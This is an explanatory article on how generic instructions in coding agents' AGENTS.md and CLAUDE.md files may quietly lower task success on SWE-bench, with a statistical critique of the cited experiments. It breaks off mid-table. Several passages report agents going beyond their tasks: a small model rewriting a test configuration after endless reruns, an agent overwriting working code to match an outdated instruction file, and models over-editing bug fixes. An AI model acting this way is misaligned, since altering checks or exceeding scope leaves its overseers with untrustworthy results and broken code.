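# Silent performance regressions from well-intentioned instructions in AI agent configuration files

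## Instruction files and what a silent regression is

An instruction file is a text file of standing instructions that an AI agent loads at the start of every session. The two common names are AGENTS.md, an open format that most coding agents accept, and CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's agent Claude Code looks for first. Software teams use these files to tell the agent what a new colleague would learn from code review, such as which command runs the tests and which folders to leave alone. Some instructions look sensible ("follow the existing code style", "handle edge cases") but seem to lower the share of tasks that a capable agent completes. A silent regression is a drop of this kind that the team's tests do not reveal.

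### How an instruction file reaches the model

A coding agent is a language model that works on a code base through tools. The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call, such as one to list a folder or run a test. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One task can take hundreds of these steps, and the instruction file's text normally stays in the prompt throughout.

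According to Anthropic, Claude Code looks for an organisation-wide instruction file, a personal file in the user's home directory, and project files in the working directory and every directory above it. It joins them into one text, broadest first, and no file replaces another. It loads a file in a subdirectory later, when the agent opens something there. Since September 2026 Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md, by default only where it finds no CLAUDE.md for the project. Codex works similarly. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes a global file followed by at most one file per directory, from the project root down to the working directory, up to a combined 32 KiB unless the user raises the limit.

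The outcome is less clear when two files disagree. In Codex, the text closest to the working directory is supposed to take precedence because it comes last. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick one of two contradictory instructions arbitrarily. In both products, the model resolves the conflict as it reads, and no code checks the result.

The instruction file ranks below the system prompt, which holds the vendor's instructions to the model. Codex assigns each part of the prompt a role, in this order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. According to Bolin, Codex puts instruction files in a message with the user role, ahead of the request. Claude Code also delivers the file as a user message after the system prompt. The file therefore has about the same standing as something the user typed before the request. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) notes that under the AGENTS.md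 convention, the user's request takes precedence if it conflicts with the file.

A skill is a folder of instructions for one procedure, such as a release checklist. Only its name and description load at the start, and the body loads when the agent needs it. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed moment, whatever the model decides. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) recommends hooks or permission settings for anything that must never happen, because a model under pressure can fail to follow a written rule. A line in the project's main instruction file loads into every session, for every engineer, whether or not it bears on the task, and unlike a hook it isn't guaranteed to take effect. Someone may have added it after one annoying mistake.

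Here is an invented file for a small web shop:

```
- Run the tests with `make test`; plain `pytest` skips the database setup.
- Payment code lives in `services/billing/`.
- Follow the existing code style.
- Handle edge cases.
- Read the existing tests before you change a function.
- Do not refactor unrelated code.
- Do not add new dependencies.
- Never edit anything under `generated/`.
```

The line about payment code is a fact. The lines about `make test`, code style, edge cases and existing tests are directives, which ask the agent to do something. The last three lines are prohibitions. Even a skilled programmer couldn't guess the `make test` line, but a strong agent probably matches the surrounding style without being told. When researchers tested instructions one at a time, general directives like the one about style were the ones that did badly.

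### How common the files are and what they contain

Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, counted 1.4 million AGENTS.md files in public GitHub repositories on 27 November 2026, up from about 20,000 in August 2025. The earlier number is a round figure from the format's website, so the 70-fold growth is approximate. Large projects often keep one file per package, so the number of projects is smaller, with 719,000 repositories having an AGENTS.md at the top level. The same search found 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files.

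Those counts include many small personal projects. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular and active repositories in October 2026 and found an instruction file at the root of 26.3% of them, and of 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. Among projects with instructions, the median length was 818 words, and a tenth had more than 3,000. Four in five had edited their instructions since creating them.

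Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the main breakdown by individual instruction in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, which also reports many of the key experiments on this subject. They collected 679 files from GitHub, made up of 486 CLAUDE.md files and 193 .cursorrules files (the equivalent for the code editor Cursor), and extracted 42,199 instructions. Removing duplicates and fragments shorter than 30 characters, and capping each repository at 200 instructions, left 25,532. A language model sorted these into six categories, and its labels matched human labels for 87% of the 200 instructions that people checked.

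| Category | Share of the 25,532 instructions | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Project-specific | 64.9% | where this project keeps its API key |
| Behaviour and persona | 10.8% | "think step by step" |
| Tools and process | 8.9% | "run tests before committing" |
| Code style | 6.5% | formatting conventions |
| Architecture | 5.8% | how to structure the code |
| Safety | 3.0% | "do not modify unrelated files" |

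"Safety" here mostly means keeping the agent's changes within bounds. The 3.0% is not the share of prohibitions, because a prohibition like "never edit anything under `generated/`" could just as well count as project-specific. Zarzycki classified statements by how they instruct, and prohibitions made up 15.8% of a repository's binding statements on average.

The 6.5% for code style can also mislead, because it is a share of instructions and a typical file holds dozens of them. Counting by repository, Zarzycki found at least one rule on code conventions or quality in 74.4%. So most files contain some of the general advice under suspicion, though it makes up only a small part of each. The topic labels are rough, since a human reviewer agreed with the models' subject areas only 43 to 50% of the time.

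Zhang and colleagues tested only the five categories that could apply to any project, since a note about one project's API key is useless in another. These categories make up about a third of what people write, so the results don't cover the project-specific remainder.

### What counts as a silent regression

Programmers use "regression" for a change that breaks something that used to work. Here, a silent regression is a drop in an agent's success rate that is caused by a change but not revealed by the tests in use.

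Suppose an agent completes 70 out of 100 typical tasks. Someone adds a line to its instruction file, and it now completes 64. Nothing crashes, and because the agent already failed 30 times in 100, each of the six extra failures looks like an ordinary one. The team's test suite won't help much, because it checks the product's code and doesn't measure how often the agent succeeds. Zhang and colleagues warned of this when they wrote that well-intentioned directives may cause regressions that are "invisible to standard testing". It can happen to vendors too, as it did to Anthropic with a length limit in April 2026.

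A silent regression is different from an ignored instruction. Sharma reports that agents follow most instructions in real AGENTS.md files but consistently ignore some. When an instruction is ignored, the file's owner sees code in the wrong style or a missing test and can act on it. In a silent regression, the agent may follow the instruction exactly and fail the task as a result.

Extra cost is also separate from a silent regression, because time and money appear on a bill and lost tasks don't. Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues, whose study Kearns summarises, tested instruction files with four coding agents and found that the files raised the number of steps and the cost without significantly changing task success. Jai Lal Lulla and colleagues found, by contrast, that runs with an AGENTS.md had a 28.64% lower median runtime on 124 tasks. Which result is closer to the truth may depend on the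 project.

Instructions that give up some success on purpose are the hardest to classify. One of OpenAI's sample files has the agent ask for confirmation before it adds a production dependency. An agent working alone overnight will sometimes stop there with the task unfinished, and a benchmark would count that as a failure even though the owner wanted the agent to stop. "Follow the existing code style" is less clear. A team might well prefer 64 tidy patches to 70 untidy ones, but the regression is silent if the team believes the instruction didn't reduce the number of successful patches. Identifying a silent regression therefore requires knowing what the owner wanted and knew, as well as measuring the fall in success rate.

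### How researchers measure the effect

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the tasks are built. Each one starts from a resolved issue, usually a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python repositories. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must resolve the issue without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that the agent's change hasn't broken anything else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for faults.

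The success rate is the share of tasks solved. Researchers give differences in percentage points, so a fall from 50% to 45% is five points. The hidden tests check the code's behaviour, so a patch earns no credit for following the project's house style. An instruction about style can therefore do little to raise the success rate, but it may lower it.

The benchmark has its own faults. When OpenAI audited 138 of the Verified tasks that one of its models solved only inconsistently, 59.4% had serious problems in the tests or the description. Frontier models had also seen some of the solutions in training. Both faults distort an absolute score more than a comparison of two instruction files on one model, because they affect both sides of the comparison. They still matter because studies of instructions rely on tasks with inconsistent results. Zhang and colleagues found in pilot runs that their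 agent always solved 47% of the tasks and never solved 27%, whatever the instructions. They ran all 500 tasks three times without instructions and kept the 58 that the agent solved once or twice. These are called discriminative tasks because an instruction can help or hurt the agent's results on them.

This choice magnifies changes in the score. A ten-point change on 58 tasks is about six tasks, or just over one point on the full benchmark if results on the other 442 tasks stay the same.

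A one-point change in an agent's score is well within its normal variation between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in all. Each set-up's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, though nothing had changed between runs. The variation remained even with the model's temperature set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its choice of words. Results on single tasks vary even more than total scores. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail across two runs with no relevant difference. Repeating a test a few times may not be enough to show which agent is better. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times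 each on one machine-learning task, and calculated that comparisons based on three runs would put the weaker pairing ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

The usual remedy is a paired comparison, in which the agent attempts the same tasks under two conditions, such as with and without an instruction file. Only the discordant pairs, the tasks solved under one condition and failed under the other, provide evidence about which condition is better.

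Suppose the file made no difference at all. Some tasks would still flip, and on a task that the agent solves half the time, two identical runs disagree half the time. But each flip would be as likely to favour one condition as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test gives the probability that fair coins would split at least as unevenly as the real pairs did. With *n* discordant pairs, of which the smaller group has *k*, and *k* less than half of *n*:

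p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*.

Zhang and colleagues, for example, compared no instructions with files picked at random from the community on the 58 tasks. The agent solved 12 tasks only with the files and 4 only without them. The other 42 had the same result either way, so the test excludes them. With *n* = 16 and *k* = 4, p is 2 × 2,517 / 65,536, or 0.077. Researchers usually call a result significant only if p is below 0.05, so this one is not significant, even though the success rate rose by 13.8 points. A hand-written file produced the same rise with 14 tasks gained and 6 lost, but p was higher, at 0.115, because the same net gain is weaker evidence when more tasks flip in both directions.

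A harmful instruction is hard to detect statistically. If an agent loses five tasks and gains none, p = 0.063. It must lose at least six, with none gained, for p to fall below 0.05.

Nearly all of these measurements come from Python bug fixing. Zhang and colleagues tested only one agent, Claude Code with the since-superseded Claude Opus 4.6, and only on Python tasks. The files are used much more widely, and among popular repositories Zarzycki found them most often in TypeScript projects, at 40.8%. Bug fixing also rewards small, exact patches, and Zhang and colleagues caution that "do not refactor" may look less useful on a benchmark that rewards broader changes. Little is known about how the same instructions affect agents that build new features or write no code.

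## What happened when single instructions were tested

The most direct evidence that one sensible instruction can lower an agent's success rate comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They wrote 18 instructions as examples of good practice and tried them one at a time on Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. Their main finding is that only prohibitions helped and only directives did harm. The individual results are weaker than this suggests, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with another agent or model.

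### Taking one instruction out of the file

Zhang and colleagues ran a leave-one-out test on a file of 18 instructions. With the full file, the agent solved 23 of 35 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 65.7%. They then reran the 35 tasks once for each instruction, with only that instruction removed. If the agent did better without an instruction, they counted it as harmful.

They ignored changes of five points or less. One task is worth 2.9 points here, so a change of two tasks was enough to earn an instruction a label. Seven of the 18 got one:

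| Instruction | Type | Success rate without it | Change (points) | Tasks lost / gained without it | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not refactor unrelated code or add unnecessary features." | Prohibition | 45.7% | −20.0 | 7 / 0 | 0.016 |
| "Do not install new dependencies unless absolutely necessary." | Prohibition | 57.1% | −8.6 | 6 / 3 | 0.508 |
| "Do not modify files unrelated to the issue." | Prohibition | 60.0% | −5.7 | 4 / 2 | 0.688 |
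| "Preserve backward compatibility unless the issue specifically requires breaking changes." | Directive | 74.3% | +8.6 | 3 / 6 | 0.508 |
| "Handle edge cases that are relevant to the issue." | Directive | 77.1% | +11.4 | 2 / 6 | 0.289 |
| "Identify and read existing test files related to the code you will change." | Directive | 80.0% | +14.3 | 3 / 8 | 0.227 |
| "Follow the existing code style and conventions of the repository." | Directive | 80.0% | +14.3 | 2 / 7 | 0.180 |

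People usually repeat these results under short labels such as "follow code style" and "handle edge cases", which leave out wording that matters. The edge-case instruction in the test covered only edge cases relevant to the issue. That sounds safer than a bare "handle edge cases", but the success rate still rose when the line was removed. The refactoring line prohibits both refactoring and unnecessary features, and the test can't separate the effects of the two prohibitions.

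The number of tasks gained and lost can be worked out from the net change and the p-value. Without the style instruction, the agent solved five more tasks than before. Gaining five and losing none would give p = 0.063, gaining six and losing one would give 0.125, and gaining seven and losing two would give 0.180, which is the value in the table. So removing the style instruction gained seven tasks and lost two, and the other 26 came out the same either way. For edge cases, the agent gained six tasks and lost two, and for refactoring it gained seven and lost none.

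These are small numbers. When only chance separates two sets of runs and *n* tasks flip between them, the totals typically differ by about √*n* tasks. Nine flips would therefore give a difference of around three tasks, or 8.6 points, even if the instruction had no effect. The style instruction's difference of five tasks is only slightly larger. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the smallest effect they could reliably detect was about 15 points, and only the refactoring result exceeds that.

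More attempts per task would have reduced the noise. The single-instruction tests and a related test of pairs took 1,688 runs, which is one attempt per task in each condition. All 18 comparisons also share the same 35 runs with the full file. If the agent failed a task by chance in those runs, that task could appear as a gain in many comparisons, whichever instruction was missing.

A change of five tasks may mean more than the p-value implies if the agent's total is usually steady from run to run. As a control for the pairs, the agent attempted the same 35 tasks five times with no instructions, and solved between 24 and 26 each time. Those totals are closer together than the flips in the table would suggest, but with only five runs, that could be luck.

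Removing any of the other eleven instructions changed the result by one task or none:

| Instruction | Change without it (points) |
|---|---|
| "Make minimal, targeted changes that directly address the issue." | −2.9 |
| "Keep functions focused and concise." | −2.9 |
| "Use meaningful variable and function names consistent with the codebase." | −2.9 |
| "Read the relevant source files to understand existing code structure and style." | 0.0 |
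| "Run the existing test suite to verify your changes don't break anything." | 0.0 |
| "If tests fail, investigate and fix the root cause rather than modifying tests." | 0.0 |
| "Ensure your changes are complete; do not leave TODOs or partial implementations." | 0.0 |
| "Write clear, readable code. Prefer explicit over clever." | 0.0 |
| "Understand the full context of the issue before proposing a fix." | +2.9 |
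| "Do not add type stubs, documentation, or formatting changes unless requested." | +2.9 |
| "Do not change the project's build or test configuration." | +2.9 |

Removing any one of these eleven instructions made no measurable difference, but they may still have an effect. A leave-one-out test measures only what an instruction adds to the other 17, and several of the 18 overlap. The line about minimal changes, for example, may have shown no effect because the refactoring line was still in the file and had the same effect.

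That argument makes the refactoring result a bit odd. When the researchers removed that line, the file still told the agent to make minimal changes, leave unrelated files alone and not add documentation or formatting changes. One would expect those lines to make up for most of the loss, yet the agent failed seven tasks it had solved with the line in place and solved no new ones. Perhaps the clause about unnecessary features matters a lot, or perhaps the instruction helps and chance made the effect look larger than it is.

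### Giving the agent one instruction alone

An add-one test avoids the problem of overlap by comparing an agent given a single instruction with the same agent given none. Zhang and colleagues chose 17 tasks that the agent had already solved without instructions, gave it each of the 18 instructions alone, and counted how many tasks it failed. The agent failed at least two tasks with 14 of the 18 instructions. It failed the most, four tasks (24%), with each of the instructions to understand the full context, keep functions concise and not install dependencies.

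Fourteen out of 18 is less alarming than it sounds, because about 11 of the 18 instructions (61%) would be expected to break at least two tasks even if none had any effect. When the researchers reran the 17 tasks with no instructions, the agent solved 15 (88.2%), so two tasks "broke" with nothing added. If each task has a 2-in-17 chance of failing on any given run, an instruction that does nothing will break two tasks on average. The chance that it breaks none is (15/17)¹⁷, or 12%, and the chance that it breaks exactly one is 27%, which leaves a 61% chance of two or more.

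| | Expected from noise alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions breaking 0 or 1 task | 7 | 4 |
| Instructions breaking 2 or more | 11 | 14 |
| Of these, breaking 4 or more | 2.4 | 3 |

Noise alone would produce 14 or more such instructions about one time in nine. The observed counts are slightly worse than expected, so they may include a little real harm, but noise could also explain them. The noise estimate is also imprecise because it rests on two failures in 17 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 36% for the true failure rate. Most of the breaks would be real damage if the rate were near 1.5%, and the instructions would appear protective if it were near 36%. Zhang and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

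The design could also detect only harm, because the agent had already solved all 17 tasks and no instruction could turn a failure into a success. An instruction that generally fixes as many tasks as it breaks would have looked purely harmful.

The two tests gave different results for some individual instructions. "Do not install new dependencies unless absolutely necessary" was the second most helpful line in the leave-one-out test but among the three worst in the add-one test. "Keep functions focused and concise" was also among the three worst, though removing it from the full file made almost no difference. An instruction may hurt on its own but help alongside others, or help on borderline tasks but hurt on easy ones. But the dependency line's good result rests on six tasks against three, and its bad result on four failures where two would be expected from noise. Both results could easily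 be due to chance, so the tests may not conflict.

### Comparing files of one type

Testing ten similar instructions together should make a shared effect easier to see than testing one. Zhang and colleagues built five files of ten instructions each, four with a single type of instruction and one with a mixture, and ran each file on the 58 discriminative tasks.

| File | Success rate | Tasks solved |
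|---|---|---|
| Tools and process | 63.8% | 37 |
| Mixed | 62.1% | 36 |
| Safety | 60.3% | 35 |
| Code style | 56.9% | 33 |
| Architecture | 53.4% | 31 |

The best and worst files differ by only six tasks. Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions, gives p = 0.549, so differences at least this large would appear more than half the time if the files all worked equally well. No pair of files differed significantly either.

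The order of the results only partly supports the single-instruction findings. Style instructions did rather badly in both. But if prohibitions are what helps, the safety file should have come first, since safety instructions mostly keep changes within bounds. The process file did better than the safety file, although a typical process instruction is a directive like "run tests before committing". The line about reading test files, one of the two worst in the leave-one-out test, is also a process instruction.

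It isn't clear whether the style file lowered the success rate. The agent solved 56.9% of the 58 tasks with the style file, compared with 50.0% in one experiment without instructions and an average of 60.3% over three passes in another.

### Do prohibitions do better than directives?

All three helpful instructions in the leave-one-out test are prohibitions, and all four harmful ones are directives. None of the single results is strong, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their case for prohibitions depends on this pattern, not on the significance of any one instruction.

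Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a split this clean would occur by chance. There are 35 ways to choose three helpful instructions from the seven, and only one of them selects the three prohibitions. So p = 1/35, or 0.029, which would normally count as significant.

However, that figure depends on the five-point threshold, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer five points to ten. With a ten-point threshold, one helpful prohibition and three harmful directives remain. The split is still perfect, but there are only four ways to choose one instruction from four, so p rises to 0.25.

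The threshold also hides two of the five prohibitions, the lines about type stubs and build configuration, which each fell just on the harmful side, by one task. Across all 18 instructions, the prohibitions added an average of 5.7 points and the directives subtracted an average of 3.3. Without the refactoring line, the prohibitions' average drops to 2.1 points. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares how the two groups rank and needs no threshold, gives a p of about 0.13 for all 18 instructions. The results therefore tend in the direction that the paper reports, but a good part of that tendency comes from the refactoring line.

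The result also depends on what counts as a prohibition. "Preserve backward compatibility unless the issue specifically requires breaking changes" is grammatically a directive, but it asks for the same thing as "do not break backward compatibility", and Zhang and colleagues filed it under safety, alongside the prohibitions. If it counts as a prohibition, one of the four harmful instructions moves to the other group and, with only seven instructions in total, Fisher's p becomes 0.14, which is no longer significant. "Make minimal, targeted changes" is also a directive, but it asks for nearly the same thing as the refactoring line.

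Testing many instructions at once creates a further problem. If an instruction does nothing, a test at the 5% level still has up to a 5% chance of calling its effect significant. For 18 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 0.60

The one significant result among the 18 could therefore easily be a false alarm. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) point out in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that McNemar's exact test is conservative, meaning that it gives false alarms less often than the nominal 5% of the time, so the 60% is an upper limit. With seven flipped tasks, for example, only a split of seven against none reaches significance, and that happens by chance 1.6% of the time. The false-alarm rate averages 2.6% for the seven instructions in the first table. If the other eleven are similar, the chance of at least one false alarm is still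 about 40%.

The usual correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which raises the refactoring result from 0.016 to 0.28. For the result to remain significant after this correction, the agent would have had to lose ten tasks and gain none. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result wouldn't remain significant under a strict correction.

The results for style and edge cases call for even more caution because they weren't significant to begin with. If none of the 18 instructions had any effect, we would expect up to five p-values of 0.29 or less. The experiment produced four, for refactoring, style, test files and edge cases. This is reason to suspect that "follow the existing code style" hurts performance, but hardly enough to say that it lowers an agent's performance by 14 points.

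### Evidence from other agents and models

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) cites the finding about prohibitions and describes the evidence on written rules as mixed, but doesn't retest the finding. Several other studies test one instruction or one kind of request, and some are relevant to whether the benefit comes from the "do not" form.

The strongest evidence comes from Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*. They put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to repair them. Models often rewrote far more than necessary. In one case, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines when changing one would have been enough. The researchers then tested a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible" in 50 settings, each a model with or without extended reasoning. The share of repairs that passed the tests on the first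 attempt rose by 2.3 percentage points overall (95% interval 1.5 to 3.1), and it rose in 40 of the 50 settings. The average pass rate for a group of smaller open models rose from 78.8% to 82.8%.

That request means much the same as "do not refactor unrelated code", but is worded as a directive. The gain also persisted when Zhu and colleagues paraphrased the request. The refactoring result is more believable because a similar request helps many other models, but the "do not" form now looks less important. The benefit may come from limiting the scope of the change, however that is phrased. The test differed considerably from using an instruction file, because the functions averaged about ten lines, the model worked without an agent's tools, and the request came with the task. A gain of 2.3 points is also much smaller than 20, although the choice of tasks must explain part of that gap, because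 borderline tasks exaggerate any effect.

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, come closest to separating form from content. They added one instruction to the end of existing instruction files for 86 tasks and worded it in several ways. As a directive, it told the agent to put a marker comment under the first line of every Python function it added or changed. As a prohibition, it told the agent never to add or change a function without that comment. They then measured how often the agent complied:

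| Agent and model | Directive | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Compliance was lower for the prohibition in all four rows, and significantly so for Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b. So "never" has no general advantage when the content stays the same. But this prohibition was a double negative that in effect asks the agent to do something, and Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence per style. They also measured compliance, not success. An instruction that the agent ignores can't do much harm, so a form that agents follow less often might even be safer.

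Two larger studies tested instructions about running and writing tests and found little effect on success. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told three agents not to run tests or project scripts on 200 SWE-bench tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 solved 63% of the tasks with this instruction and 64% without it. Averaged over Claude Code and Codex, the gap was 1.25 percentage points and not significant. The open-source agent OpenCode solved 10% either way. This fits with the leave-one-out test, where removing "run the existing test suite" changed nothing. However, Lin and colleagues had left the projects' dependencies uninstalled, so agents that disobeyed mostly got error messages. Their result shows how little these agents lose when they can't run tests, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

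In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave four models a prompt that either encouraged or discouraged writing new test files, and ran each on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents changed their behaviour as asked on 36.8 to 93.2% of tasks, depending on the model. The number of tasks solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was significant.

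This does not rule out large effects from single instructions. A 14-point effect on the 58 discriminative tasks is only about eight tasks, or 1.6 points on the full benchmark, which is well inside the range that Chen and colleagues found. One line could make a team's agent fail eight more tasks in 500, and a study of this size would probably miss it.

Other results suggest that a line matters most when it addresses a mistake the agent would otherwise make. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) looks at projects whose instruction file no longer matches the code. Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. After the researchers added one sentence that made agents follow the existing code, Codex CLI didn't rewrite working code in any run. Claude Code never rewrote working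 code, with or without the sentence, so the sentence made no difference on that measure.

Griffiths (2026), in *Measuring AGENTS.md*, saw something similar with GitHub Copilot CLI. The agent never touched two protected files, with or without an instruction file, so the boundaries in the file made no visible difference. Griffiths does credit a line about keeping changes scoped with making patches 26% smaller on one task. The evidence is thin, at two tasks with five runs per condition, and it concerns cost and patch size more than success. It also shows that a single run can mislead. On the harder task, the first comparison made the agent look 44% slower with the file, but over five runs the median was 9 to 10% better with it.

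Directives can also help a lot when they contain something the model couldn't know. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, built a tool that adds one instruction at a time to a project and keeps it only if results improve over repeated runs. The test project had its own conventions, such as reading the current time only through a particular module. With the instructions the tool kept, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on new tasks involving those conventions rose by 55 points. Working code could count as a failure in this study if it broke a convention, so "follow the existing code style" might raise the success rate here in a way it couldn't on SWE-bench.

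Giampieri also planted three harmful instructions that loaded as intended, but the tool's results were inconclusive for all three. The agent mostly failed the test tasks even without these instructions, so they had little room to lower its success rate. The add-one test had the opposite problem, because the agent already passed every task and an added instruction couldn't improve its results. A fair test of an instruction needs discriminative tasks, where the agent's success rate has room to rise or fall.

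To repeat the 18-instruction test on another agent or model, the researchers would have to screen for borderline tasks again rather than just rerun the same 35 tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), which compared two agents on 17 tasks, found that each agent had different borderline tasks. A newer model may always solve tasks that Opus 4.6 solved half the time, and on those tasks a helpful instruction and a useless one would get the same score.

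## How a sensible instruction can lower task success

Success rates don't explain why an agent would do worse with "follow the existing code style" in its instruction file, but there are four plausible explanations. An instruction can create extra work, interfere with the model's reasoning, lead the agent to overrule correct code, or conflict with another instruction. In coding agents, researchers have traced the full path from an instruction to a failed test only for the overruling of correct code. The other three explanations rest partly on inference.

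### Extra work

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an instruction such as "read test files" adds activities that "compete for attention with the core task". They inferred this from success rates, but traces, which record an agent's steps, can show more directly whether instructions add work.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared the traces of four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. The agents attempted 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 newer tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories. They attempted each task once without an instruction file and once with a model-generated one. They also attempted the newer tasks once with the developers' own file.

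When given a configuration file, the agents ran more tests and searched, read and wrote more files. They also used the tools the file named. Agents called `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that gap may be because projects that mention `uv` are the ones that need it.

The two GPT models also generated more reasoning tokens, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. The increase was 14 to 22% for GPT-5.2 and 2 to 10% for GPT-5.1 mini. Some of the extra work was wasted. GPT-5.1 mini ran several commands to find the instruction file and then read it, sometimes more than once, although the harness had already put the text in its prompt.

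Instructions create work, but the traces don't show that this work makes tasks fail. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant change in success overall. When they removed the section on testing from the generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 16 to 21%, and its success rate didn't change significantly.

Unneeded checks may not lower task success, because they rarely change the code. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, studied agents that check more than a task requires, for example by rerunning a test that has already passed. They gave four frontier models 48 small tasks. When the request didn't specify how much to check, the models over-checked in 64 to 98% of runs, depending on the model. Those runs passed 98.8 to 100% of the time, compared with 100% for the others, but took about 1.5 times as long. At 316 of the 317 points where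 a small model's successful runs first went beyond what the task required, neither the unneeded action nor the alternative changed the repository.

Over-checking sometimes led the small model to fail. In those runs, it kept running the full test suite until it either rewrote the test configuration or ran out of time or steps. These failures were rare, and almost every run in the study succeeded. The same habit might cause more failures on borderline tasks, where an agent has less time and fewer steps to spare.

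Telling the agent when to stop helped a lot. When the request specified the checks, such as running one named test once, the models went beyond those checks in only 3 to 21% of runs. The instruction "Identify and read existing test files" gives no stopping point.

Extra edits are riskier than extra checks, because they change the code that the hidden tests examine. The following example is an illustration, not a case from a study. In a web shop, this function turns the text in the quantity field of an order form into a number:

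```python
def parse_quantity(text):
    return int(text.strip())
```

According to a bug report, checkout crashes when the form has no quantity field, because the function then receives `None`. The report asks for a missing field to count as 1. A narrow patch adds two lines:

```python
def parse_quantity(text):
    if text is None:
        return 1
    return int(text.strip())
```

Now suppose the instruction file contains "Handle edge cases that are relevant to the issue." The agent also considers what happens when a customer types something that isn't a number, and writes this:

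```python
def parse_quantity(text):
    if text is None:
        return 1
    try:
        return int(text.strip())
    except ValueError:
        return 1
```

The hidden tests check that a missing field gives 1, and both patches pass. They also check that the text "two" still raises a `ValueError`, because the checkout page catches that error and asks the customer to correct the form. The wider patch returns 1 instead, so the task fails. The agent followed the instruction, its patch looks careful, and nothing in the bug report ruled the change out.

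On another task, the hidden tests might check an edge case that a narrow patch misses, and the same instruction would help. Zhang and colleagues' result fits both possibilities, since removing the edge-case line made some failing tasks pass and some passing tasks fail. Zhu, Lim and Kan found that models often rewrite far more than a bug requires, which also makes it believable that some patches failed because they were too wide. But success rates can't show how wide the failed patches were, so this explanation remains an inference.

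### Interference from the instruction itself

An instruction might do harm even when it only asks for what the model would do anyway. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. When a model solved a problem correctly, they gave it the same problem again with features of its answer as constraints, such as the answer's length, its method or a word it didn't contain. The model had therefore already shown that it could solve the problem while meeting the constraints.

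Their measure, SustainScore, is the share of solved problems that the model still solves with the constraints:

SustainScore = E[ Jₓ( M(x ⊕ C) ) ], averaged over x in X_succ, with C drawn from Gen(M(x))

Here M(x) is model M's answer to problem x, and X_succ is the set of problems it solved without constraints. Gen extracts the constraints C from the successful answer M(x), and ⊕ appends them to the problem in the prompt. Jₓ is 1 if the new answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A model that solves 200 problems without constraints and 170 of them with constraints scores 85%.

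Each prompt contained five constraints, one each on method, length, style, keywords and structure. Scripts extracted the length and keyword constraints, and a language model wrote the rest. When people checked 200 of the constraints, 195 matched the original answer. The test covered 21 models on 1,000 maths problems, 1,200 questions that require combining several facts, and about 300 programming problems. Results for eight of the models, in per cent, were:

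| Model | Maths | Multi-fact questions | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 | 87.4 |
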